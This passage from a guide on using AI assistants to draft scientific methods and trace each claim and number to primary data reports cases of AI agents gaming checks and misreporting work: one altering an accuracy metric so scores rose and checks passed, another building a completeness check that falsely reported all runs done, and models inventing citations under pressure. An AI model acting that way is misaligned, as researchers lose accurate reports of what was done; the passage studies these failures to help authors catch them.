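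OpenAI's guidance on assumptions also concerns what the user wants more than what happened in a laboratory. In a version from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while limiting side effects. An agent can reasonably fill in the name of an output file, but if it fills in the reason for excluding a mouse, it invents part of the experiment.

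Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Those scores cover the whole Spec, including safety and the handling of conflicting instructions, so they don't measure how often a model asks about a missing detail instead of assuming one. An author who wants to see the gaps should therefore ask for them explicitly.

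### Instructions for a draft with visible gaps

For the methods paragraph of the mouse paper, the author could paste in the fuller notes and add these instructions:

> Write only the methods paragraph for the latency test. It can be as short as the notes allow. Use only the notes below for facts about the experiment, and after each claim, name the entry that supports it. If the notes lack a detail that a reader would expect, write MISSING and name the detail. Do not guess the detail, write around it, or replace it with phrases such as "as is standard" or "following established methods". After the paragraph, list everything you added that the notes do not state, however minor.

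A good response might look like this:

> We tested 24 mice, 12 in each group (Animals). MISSING: how the team assigned mice to groups. The person timing the mice knew the groups (Blinding). We excluded two drug mice because the maze door jammed during their trials (Exclusions). Latency was the time in seconds from release to goal, averaged over three trials on one day (Latency). We compared latency between the groups with a two-sided Welch's t-test (Test). ADDED: that the test compared latency; the notes name the test and a script called latency.R, but not the measure the script tests. MISSING: whether the test included the two excluded mice.

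The draft isn't ready for a journal, but the author can search it for "MISSING" to find what still needs to be settled. The item under "Added" is probably right, but listing it there gives the author a reason to open the script and confirm it, which an ordinary draft would not.

The evidence for these instructions varies in strength. The advice to draft one section at a time rests mainly on the experience of Schwartz, whose reviews before each section found missing results and altered formulas. His failed attempt to get a whole paper from one prompt is weaker evidence, because that prompt asked the models to do the physics as well as the writing. He didn't compare different ways of dividing the draft. Still, an author is more likely to read one new paragraph carefully than 20 new pages.

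Schwartz also found that Claude works better with material it can look up than with material it has to remember, which supports keeping a separate file for each task or experiment. Claude was working in a folder that held the whole project, though, so the finding doesn't show that an author should withhold files from other experiments. Supplying only the relevant files is a practical precaution against the assistant taking a number from the wrong experiment, but leaving out a relevant file creates an avoidable gap.

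The one-sentence instruction in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* provides some experimental support for placeholders, but in Usman's form-filling test most of the models ignored the option to admit a gap. An author can try the instructions on notes with a known gap to see whether the assistant marks it, and can remove any minimum length as a further precaution. Asking the assistant to be accurate does not replace these steps and can backfire.

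Asking for source pointers is practical advice that neither Schwartz nor these experiments tested. Its main benefit is showing the author where to look. A pointer can be wrong, or lead to a real entry that doesn't support the claim, so the author still has to open the source. The pointers in this example lead only to the notes, and the author has to follow the file paths there to the primary material.

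The ban on certain phrases comes from Schwartz's standing instructions to Claude. He prohibited "this becomes" and "for consistency" as ways to skip steps, and required Claude to show the calculation or write "I don't know". He reports that such instructions helped a little with false claims of verification, "but not enough". The phrases in the mouse example are an untested adaptation of his rule to a methods section. An assistant can also still skip a step by using words that aren't banned.

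Schwartz often asked Claude to list its errors. He doesn't report asking for a list of additions, but the same problems are likely. Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so he repeated the request until it found nothing new. But when he pressed it for a long time, it would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want. An author who keeps demanding more additions may therefore get some that aren't real, though checking them against the notes takes little time. A short or empty list is more dangerous because it may be incomplete. Schwartz discovered the altered uncertainty plot after Claude had run out of errors to report.

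## Tracing each claim to its source with a ledger

Authors need to check each claim in a draft against the primary material, even when the draft's gaps are marked. A claim ledger is a table, such as an ordinary spreadsheet, in which the author lists each claim with its source, the exact location in that source and the result of the check.

### Filling in the ledger

The author first splits the draft into claims and gives each its own row in the ledger, keeping the draft's wording but replacing words such as "they" with what they refer to. The author then opens the primary material for each claim, records the page, column or line, and copies out the supporting words or value, because someone who writes only "lab book, p. 41" may be relying on a memory of the page. Finally, the author compares the claim with the evidence, chooses one of five verdicts, and changes the draft if necessary.

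| Verdict | When it applies | What the author does |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source supports everything the claim states | Keeps the claim |
| Supported only in a narrower form | The source supports a weaker or more specific statement | Narrows the claim to that statement |
| Author's own inference | The claim follows from the sources by calculation or reasoning, but no source states it | Shows the calculation, or words the claim as an interpretation |
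| Contradicted | The source conflicts with the claim | Corrects or deletes the claim |
| No source found | A search of the likely records turned up nothing | Deletes the claim or reports the gap |

Four rows for the assistant's first draft of the mouse paragraph might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | Source and location | Supporting words or value | Verdict | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
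| We excluded two mice from the drug group | Lab book, p. 41 | "D4 and D9 out, door jammed" | Supported | No change |
| We excluded the two mice because they did not explore the maze | Lab book, p. 41 | "D4 and D9 out, door jammed" | Contradicted | "because the maze door jammed during their trials" |
| We randomly assigned the mice | Searched the lab book and project folder, asked the animal technician | None | No source found | "We have no record of how we assigned mice to groups" |
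| The drug improves spatial memory | data/latency.csv, column mean_s | Group means of 34.0 s (drug) and 41.5 s (control) | Supported only in a narrower form | "Drug-treated mice reached the goal sooner than controls" |

The first two rows come from the same sentence and the same page of the lab book but get opposite verdicts. The third row lists where the author looked, so that a colleague who knows of another place can suggest it. The fourth row settles only the wording, and the author still needs to check separately whether 34.0 s is the mean of ten mice or twelve.

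The draft's "10 remaining drug mice" would count as the author's own inference, because it takes a calculation. Interpretations can count as the author's own inference too. For example, the author could write that the shorter times may reflect better memory, as long as the sentence also says the mice may have run faster. An inference by the assistant becomes the author's own only when the author has followed the reasoning and agrees with it.

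The ledger should keep the claim, the evidence and the verdict in separate columns, and retain the original wording after the draft changes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends this separation for AI research agents, so that new evidence can overturn a claim without anyone rewriting the history. It also warns that a claim record only helps people review a claim and doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

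### How finely to split the draft

If a row contains a claim with several parts, evidence for one part can seem to support the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that an automatic fact-checker tended to accept such claims when it had evidence for only some of their parts.

Splitting a sentence too finely causes a different problem, because the pieces can lose their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One method splits this into short facts, including "France has a population of 64.5 million". That fact omits the year and the exclusion, so a checker might compare it with a figure for another year or territory. A second method keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year makes the entire claim fail even if the population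 is right.

Their solution is to keep the main statement together with its conditions but judge each part separately. They tested it on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and compared the accuracy scores with human judgements. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.91, depending on the checking model, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the two older methods, so the choice of method made little difference to the overall score. Judging each part separately does, however, show an author which part of a sentence to fix.

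The mouse draft has such a sentence: "Drug-treated mice were faster than controls (34.0 s versus 41.5 s; Student's t-test, 22 degrees of freedom, p = 0.03)." The author can keep it in one block of the ledger, with the main statement first and a line below it for each mean, the test, the degrees of freedom and the p value. The author would then mark the test as wrong on its own line, because the laboratory used Welch's t-test.

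A prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires that when a statement is split into smaller claims, every name, number, date, place and qualifier in the original appears in at least one of them, and nothing is added or dropped. An author can give this rule to an assistant and let it prepare the rows. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system for veterinary answers, reports a check of 120 passages that the system had split. The check found problems in 11, most of them minor. Five splits slightly changed the meaning and three left a passage partly unsplit, but none invented or omitted a claim. Because a change in meaning could lead an author to check a claim that the draft doesn't make, each row needs a quick comparison with the draft.

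The number of rows also affects the ledger's error rate. The sentence about the excluded mice contains one error, which counts as one failed row out of one if the author leaves the sentence whole, or one out of two if the author splits it. *DecMetrics* (2025) makes the same point about automatic fact-checkers, whose scores change with the number of claims they extract. A supervisor therefore can't compare two papers by their percentage of failed rows unless the authors split sentences in the same way.

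### Where to start and what to check first

The author needs to check in both directions, starting from the draft, because an assistant expanding notes is more likely to add claims than to omit them. A shorter pass from the sources to the draft then finds omissions. For example, according to the notes, the person timing the mice knew the groups. Deleting "blinded" from the draft removes the false statement, but the draft still omits this fact.

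An author can also fill in the ledger before drafting and give it to the assistant in place of the notes. The assistant then starts with claims the author has already checked, but it can still add others, so the author needs to compare the finished draft with the ledger.

When time is short, the author should start with statements about the team's work that no outsider could check, such as how it assigned, excluded and measured the animals. Next come the claims in the abstract and the results they depend on, which other people will repeat, and then any step where the study departed from common practice, because assistants tend to replace unusual details with familiar ones. General background comes last. Nobody has tested this order. It leaves some claims unchecked, and the ledger should show which ones.

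Checking a draft only against the notes, as authors short of time may do, can miss false claims. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that runs experiments and writes papers about them, had planned to test a model with several settings of cross-validation, a method that repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. After later changes, the code effectively tested only one setting, but the paper still described them all. Someone comparing the paper with the plan would have marked the claim "supported", because the mismatch was visible only in the code and its output.

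Notes written for an assistant have the same weakness, because they record what the author believed when writing them. In the ledger, they should serve as an index to the lab book or data file. Sometimes the notes are the only record, for instance when nobody wrote down the reason for an exclusion at the time. The author should then enter "notes only" as the source, so that a co-author can see that the claim rests on someone's memory.

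### A ledger that found errors in a third of the claims

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) describes a case in which a ledger was a condition of publication. Gozel had written a set of criteria, citing five outside sources, for assessing software that uses language models to score other AI systems. Every quantitative claim had to be traceable to a verbatim quotation at a stated place in a fixed version of its source. An automatic check blocked publication until every claim passed.

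Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed the check. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. In one case, two versions of the criteria gave the same headline figure but assigned it to different arms of an experiment, and nobody noticed until the software compared each version with the source. Gozel corrected all five claims before publication and made the ledger public, including the original wording and dated notes on each correction. Of the 26 claims in the final ledger, 25 had passed the check and one was marked as Gozel's own arithmetic.

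The case shows that a ledger can find errors an attentive author has missed, but not how common such errors are. Even if the 15 claims were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 15% to 58%. But they were all one author's claims about five sources, and that author also designed the check, reported the result and is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The claims were also all quantitative, so the result may not apply to other kinds of claims, such as whether a study was blinded.

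Gozel presents the text as "written carefully, by an author who had read the papers", without a deadline, and doesn't mention whether an assistant helped to draft it. The failure rate therefore doesn't show that the problem is peculiar to assistants. Older studies give firmer evidence that it isn't. Fu and Schneider (2025), in *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications*, cite a 2015 analysis of 28 studies, which found that 25.4% of citations in medical papers misrepresented their source. Those papers appeared years before today's AI assistants. Authors should therefore also put sentences they wrote themselves in the ledger.

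When a ledger requires verbatim quotations, software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but someone still has to judge whether they support the claim. The ledger also has no effect if nobody acts on it. In the same paper's experiment, Gozel tried to trace each hidden test of some computer programs to a sentence in the task description and flagged the tests that had none. Two unjustified tests still went into the final runs. Removing them later lowered one average score from 0.68 to 0.52 but did not change the main counts.

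### Testing the assistant's source pointers

An assistant that names a source for every claim seems to fill in half the ledger. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested how reliable such attributions are, using 2,500 pairs of questions and documents, including scientific papers, legal contracts and medical texts. They had a model answer each question from the whole document, then asked it which sentences the answer came from. Finally, they asked the question again, supplying only those sentences.

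| Model | Same answer from the named sentences | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 35% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 53% | 47% |

Lin and colleagues report that roughly half of the passages failed, which fits Gemini 2 Flash but is too high for the other two models. Results were worse for questions about scientific papers, where the named sentences reproduced the answer 65%, 62% and 41% of the time respectively. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current assistants may do better. An answer can still be right when its pointer fails, because the model may have left out a sentence that the answer needed. The author then has to search the rest of the document.

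A pointer can pass this test and still not lead to real support. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper appeared. One passage that produced the right year came from the paper's reference list and gave the date of a different paper. They conclude that only a person can decide whether such a passage supports the answer.

An author can use a simple version of their test by reading only the named passage and trying to answer the question behind the claim. If the claim gives the reason for excluding two mice, the question is "Why did the team exclude them?" An entry that reads "2 drug mice excluded" is about the right mice but doesn't give the reason. For a long list, it is quicker to paste each passage into a new conversation and ask an assistant the question, but a person still needs to check any passage the assistant finds sufficient.

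Citations can fail in the same way. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of the chemistry agent ChemCrow, which attributed reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. The papers were on the right topic, so a reader who checked only their titles would not have suspected an error. Rasheed and colleagues therefore propose measuring separately how many claims have a link to evidence and how many of those links are sound. A ledger can have every cell filled in and still contain many unsound links.

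*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model may recall an answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct, but it misrepresents how the model arrived at the answer, and nobody can detect this from the text alone. This is less of a problem for the ledger, because the author needs to know whether the source supports the claim, however the assistant produced it. But it does mean that a correct pointer is no evidence that the assistant kept to the notes when it wrote the next sentence.

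### The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, which builds a ledger into the drafting process. Before writing begins, the system collects the raw results of its experiments in one folder, together with a summary of what its agents learned. Every quantitative claim must trace back to the raw results. The system may use the summary to help interpret them, but not as the source of a number. Authors should make the same distinction between their notes and primary material.

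The writing agent then produces the paper and a claim-to-source map, a list that links claims to their source files. Software checks that the links work and that the paper is complete and the right length. A separate audit agent gets a read-only copy of the folder and looks for numbers, comparisons or conclusions that contradict the data or go beyond them. If either check fails, the writing agent revises the paper and the checks run again. An optional reviewer agent can also ask the writing agent to narrow or qualify a claim.

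Lange and colleagues don't report how many links in the map are correct, or what share of errors the audit agent catches. They ran the system 70 times on five research tasks and graded the papers with an AI reviewer, but they describe the reviewer's score as a stand-in for perceived quality, not as evidence that a paper is correct.

The closest they come to a test of accuracy is a paper that researchers produced with a development version and submitted to a conference on artificial life. Before submission, the researchers changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to a claim that the two perform on par. They also removed several citations that didn't support the text. They inserted words equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%, though some edits only improved the writing. The conference accepted the paper. Since the draft came from a development version,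 the corrections don't show how well the released audit agent works.

A claim can be traced to a real output file even when the score in that file doesn't measure what the researchers intended. In two of three runs on one task, the agent changed how the system measured accuracy, letting a model vote over several answers instead of giving one. This raised the score without improving the training method under study. The altered programs passed the automatic checks, and the researchers discovered the change only in a manual audit.

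A separate agent does not guarantee an independent check either. Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence trail as the writer, so they confirm that a paper is consistent with a flawed plan without noticing the flaw. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes another system that drafts, audits and repairs a report. It stops when a quality score passes a threshold or after a maximum number of rounds, so it can finish a report while some problems remain. An author's ledger should have a stricter stopping rule, under which checking ends only when every row has a verdict and a decision.

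### Paper Pilot

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a set of instructions for an ordinary assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The assistant drafts one section at a time, and a person makes the decisions. The author must approve the work at eight gates, which cover the scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, any disagreement with an AI reviewer, each section and the final paper. Each gate has conditions that block progress. For example, an unsupported number stops the paper at the evidence gate, and an overclaim stops it at the claim gate.

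After drafting a section, the assistant lists the section's claims and labels each one a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. Each claim has a record of its exact text, evidence, approval status and changes. The author confirms that the list is complete and can overrule any label. Assumptions and placeholders can't enter the final paper unless the author accepts them as stated limitations. Jha and colleagues wrote their own paper this way and published its list of claims.

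They also tested a shortened version of the drafting rules on GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. In the citation test, the models had to write about six topics using four real papers that covered only some of them. In the results test, the models were given invented data and asked for some findings that the data didn't contain. In the revision test, the models had to make a cautious paragraph more compelling. Programs scored all the answers.

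| What the test counted | Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or wrongly attributed citations | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 120 | 0 of 108 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 34 of 135 | 0 of 60 |
| Topics without a source that the model marked as gaps | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Missing results that the model filled with an invented number | GPT-4o mini | 60 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
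| | GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Revisions that strengthened a claim or removed caution | GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Without the rules, GPT-4o mini wrote confidently about the unsupported topics without citations, while GPT-5.2 often invented citations for them. With the rules, both models marked nearly all of these gaps, which is good evidence for asking an assistant to write "MISSING". Jha and colleagues treat only the citation test as validated because the other two used small sets of made-up material.

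The models followed the rules less reliably in a further test, in which the user replied to the marked gaps by insisting that the editor would not accept placeholders. GPT-4o mini then supplied an invented or unapproved citation for 26 of 36 topics, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. An author who tells an assistant to remove the remaining gaps before a deadline may also get such citations.

These tests measured the drafting rules, not the gates. Jha and colleagues haven't measured how accurately the assistant labels claims, how often an author approves a bad one, or how much work eight approvals add. Paper Pilot treats the material that the author provides as the main source of truth, so the assistant can label an error in the notes as a grounded fact. The error will then pass every gate unless the author checks the lab book.

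## Tracing each number to the result it describes

Numbers are easy to search for in the project files, but a matching value may belong to another group, measure or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined how often this happens in papers by AI research agents, and built a program that looks for each number's correct source instead of just matching digits. They used papers and files from a public benchmark, which also shows other problems that occur when agents write up experiments.

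### The benchmark and its integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do research that nobody has done yet. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran new experiments, and submitted a paper with its code and logs.

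The instructions required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission four times against a list of integrity criteria, and only 21 of the 135 met every criterion. A single failed criterion fails a paper, so the other 114 range from nearly sound to badly wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, met 90% of the integrity criteria, but only 4 of its 15 papers passed.

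Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the individual criteria to see which ones the papers failed.

| What the criterion required | Share of verdicts that were failures |
|---|---|
| The paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The work follows the method stated in advance | 27% |
| The agent did the work it claims to have done | 26% |
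| The results of the comparison method are honest | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
| No result is typed into the code instead of calculated | 1% |

Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work actually done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine. Lee and colleagues sorted the failing papers themselves and found 90 that didn't match their code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the records, and only two with typed-in results.

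Agents also checked their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues found this in 58 of the 64 runs whose records they read. In one, Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its program scheduled only one size. Claude then built a completeness check from the program's schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. A ledger can miss numbers in the same way if the author copies its list of numbers from the assistant's source pointers instead of from the draft.

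### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to find out where the unsupported ones came from. The annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, along with the three closest matches from the agent's files, and could open other files. They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they judged 158 traceable and 53 unsupported.

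Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but described something else. The annotators found no source for the other six. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed, after adjusting for the sample's deliberate inclusion of many numbers that the program had certified. They give an example of each recurring pattern.

| Pattern | In the paper | In the agent's files |
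|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | 0.045 as the error of the proposed method | The standard deviation of the error in a different run |
| Wrong method | 0.9992 as the fidelity of the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| Wrong averaging | The mean relative error over three runs | The value from one run, or the absolute error |
| Wrong condition | 0.144 as the error of a control that used raw input | The error of a version with a learned encoder |
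| Unrelated line | 1.57 as the multiplier for extra quantum gates | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | 0.1000 as a model's result | A value from a configuration file |

The label shows where a value occurs but doesn't establish how it got into the paper. The 1.57 probably matches the timer reading by coincidence, and its real source may be missing from the files. Such coincidences can be common in large folders. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore often have a match too, and an annotator might have labelled it misattributed. Some of the 47 are hard to explain as coincidence, such as one run's value reported as the average of three. But the study is stronger evidence that unsupported numbers usually occur somewhere in the files than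 that the agents copied them from there.

The six numbers without a source weren't necessarily made up. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing, without saving them.

Two of the study's authors did the labelling. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, though only after one of them had revised four labels to fit the written rules. That annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five, all towards "wrong source". An author who checks numbers once, in a hurry, may also accept some that are attributed to the wrong source.

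### Why searching for the value fails

The simplest automatic check accepts a number if it occurs anywhere in the result files. In the two samples, this check accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted every traceable number, so the annotators could learn almost nothing from it about which numbers were traceable.

In the maze experiment, a search for "34.0" might find the mean latency of the drug mice or one control mouse's time on one trial. Rounding makes false matches more likely, because 33.96 and 34.04 both become 34.0. Tests such as GRIM and statcheck, which check a paper's numbers for inconsistencies, can also miss a misattributed number if it is a possible value for the group it is attributed to.

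### How the checker looks for the right result

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposed, but did not implement, software that compares a paper's numbers with the experiment's logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues later built and tested such a program. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so anyone can rerun it and see why it accepted a number.

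The program first collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years, so it wouldn't check "24 mice". For each number it records the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then lists the values in the agent's result files with the words that identify them, such as file names, column headings and row labels. It ignores notes, code and the text of the paper, because a number can appear there without an experiment having produced it.

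Each number then goes through three tests. In the value match, a result *u* matches a reported number *v* with *d* decimal places if *u* rounds to *v*:

> |*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the program also multiplies the result by 100, so 8.04% in the paper matches 0.0804 in a file. Used alone, this test is the simple search that accepted nearly everything.

The context score measures how well the words around a matching result fit the words around the reported number. If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set attached to the result, the score is

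> *s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| ÷ (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The denominator keeps a long description from scoring well merely because it contains many words. A score of 0 means no shared words, and 1 means identical sets. The program ignores matches in bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, then keeps the best remaining score and requires it to be at least 0.12.

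The decoy test asks whether a wrong number would have scored just as well. The program makes up to ten decoys by changing the last digits of the reported number. For 0.8749, these include 0.8747 and 0.8751. It leaves the surrounding words unchanged and scores each decoy in the same way. If *n* is the number of decoys and *b* is the number that score at least as high as the real value, then

> *p* = (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 + *n*)

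The program certifies a number only if *p* is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the reported number must beat all of them, which gives *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09. If even one decoy does as well, *p* rises to 2/11 and the number fails.

An example from the study shows how the tests work together. One paper reported that an entropy in a quantum simulation rose to 0.8749 bits. Two results in the files matched this number, and the better match was 0.87487, under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". The program certified the match because its context score was 0.38 and no decoy scored as high. The annotators also judged the number traceable.

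The other paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a model that worked from raw sensor data. This value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a training setting, and its context score of 0.11 was just below the threshold (0.12 would have met it). The program left the number uncertified, and the annotators labelled it "wrong source".

The context score is the main safeguard against misattribution. It raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoy test didn't raise that share further, but it cut the proportion of deliberately altered numbers that the program accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoy test therefore protects mainly against invented numbers that happen to match something.

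With this formula, the program can miss swapped values. Suppose a draft table swaps the two mean latencies and gives 41.5 s for the drug mice. The words around the number are "mean", "latency" and "drug". In the results file, 41.5 appears under "mean", "latency" and "control". The sets share two of four distinct words, so the score is 2 ÷ (√4 × √3), or about 0.58, far above the threshold. If the file contains no values close to 41.5, the decoys score zero and the program certifies the wrong number. A person who reads the word "control" in the file will catch the swap.

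### What it means when the program certifies a number

The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of these traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the thresholds before anyone labelled a number, so they couldn't have tuned them to the labels. In papers they had held back for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

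This accuracy limits the program to finding only about a third of the traceable numbers, so "not certified" means only that a person needs to check the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. For 18 of them, a different entry scored higher than the correct one. Another 13 scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the words about the others lowered the score. The remaining six came from places such as dense grids of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well.

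Certification also doesn't show that the experiment behind the recorded result was sound.

### A language model given the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same material the annotators had seen: the labelling guide, the number in its context and the three closest matches. The model was much better at recognising sound numbers but accepted more bad ones.

| Numbers accepted | Program | Claude Opus 5.5 |
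|---|---|---|
| Of 158 traceable numbers | 49% | 95% |
| Of 53 unsupported numbers | 7 | 19 |

The program's 49% is higher than the one third given above because the sample contains extra certified numbers. All 19 of the model's errors were misattributed numbers, so it was weakest on the mistake the study was designed to find.

The two methods work well together. Of 129 numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. When only the model accepted a number, it was right about 80% of the time. An author with both tools could therefore start with the numbers that neither accepted, then check those that only the model accepted. The program had already picked out likely matches for the model, so an assistant that has to search a whole folder by itself may do worse.

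### Differences between agents and between judges

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 of the 135 submissions. It couldn't process most of the others because their files were too large.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check, of 15 | Average share of numbers certified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 14% |
| The other six agents | 0 | 8% to 17% |

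These shares are minimums, since the program misses many traceable numbers. The share for GPT-6 Astra is based on only 113 numbers from four papers.

Claude Opus 5.5 met nearly as many integrity criteria as the OpenAI agents, but the program certified few of its numbers. The grading included only two or three criteria on numbers per paper, so the judge looked at a few prominent values, which Claude Opus 5.5 usually got right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 14 of its uncertified numbers by hand. Some were traceable but were in sentences with many other numbers, while others appeared in no file because the agent had calculated them while writing. Their tentative explanation is that its main results are correct but many of its other numbers are hard to trace. An author who has checked the numbers in an abstract can't assume that the rest of the paper is equally reliable.

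Papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours to produce, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. The slower agents were less accurate, and the link between time and failure disappeared once the analysis accounted for the agent and the task, so the difference is not evidence that long runs cause errors.

The pass rate also depended on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions under the same criteria and passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by open-weight models, with Anthropic's in between. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be due to chance. Nobody settled the disagreements, so the study doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

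A model can also grade the same paper differently on repeated runs. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 87% of them, and Claude for 58%. Claude was slightly more consistent on individual criteria, but a change in one criterion can change a paper's overall grade. An author who asks an assistant to check a draft should therefore ask which numbers lack a source rather than whether the draft passes.

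### The same error in company filings

In *Into the Unknown*, the agents wrote up computational experiments they had run themselves. An assistant that drafts from an author's files may have fewer wrong values to choose from, but it has less information about how the author produced the results. The 81% is an estimate for one benchmark and may not hold for a laboratory paper.

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, found a similar pattern when agents worked from documents other people had written. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 540 questions about US company filings. For each number in an answer, a program checked separately whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source and whether the number referred to what the answer claimed.

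GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, but that was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. The agent had copied 256 correctly, so a search of the filing would have found the number even though the answer was wrong.

Other answers had the right digits but the wrong period, unit or definition. DeepSeek's model reported Microsoft's first-quarter debt as the year-end figure. Claude turned $542 into "$0.54 million" because it treated a column in dollars as thousands of dollars. It also gave Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within a year as the company's current debt, which is slightly larger.

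Of the numbers that failed any check, 82% for Claude, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for DeepSeek passed the value check but referred to the wrong thing. These shares include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and they fall to 72%, 62% and 54% without the cases in which only the calculated result revealed the error. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample of failing numbers found the same pattern in 131 of 152. Most of the agents' numbers were right, though, and errors of this kind affected about 5% to 15% of all the numbers that Zhu and colleagues could score.

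The errors were most common where a number in the filing had no label next to it showing what it covered. When a question asked for the combined holding of a group of related firms, fewer than half of the numbers described the holding asked about. For questions about a single firm's holding on the same form, at least 88% did.

### Checking each number by hand

An author can do by hand what the program does, and can also catch errors that it misses, such as the swapped group means. For every number in the draft, the ledger should name:

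- the file
- the row and column, or the line
- the group, with the number of subjects in it
- the statistic, such as a mean, a median or a standard deviation

The unit and the time of measurement also need an entry if the file contains more than one of either. It is safer to fill in these details from the file before rereading the sentence in the draft, because someone who has just read "drug mice" may see what they expect in a column of similar numbers.

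The mouse draft's impossible average of 3.42 errors for the drug mice may still have come from a real file. Suppose the author's analysis script saves this summary as results/errors_summary.csv:

| group | n | mean_errors | sd_errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| control | 12 | 3.42 | 1.24 |
| drug | 10 | 3.10 | 1.10 |

A search for "3.42" succeeds, but the row label shows that the value belongs to the control mice. The ledger entries for this number and the drug group's latency would be:

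| Number in the draft | File and location | Group | Statistic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
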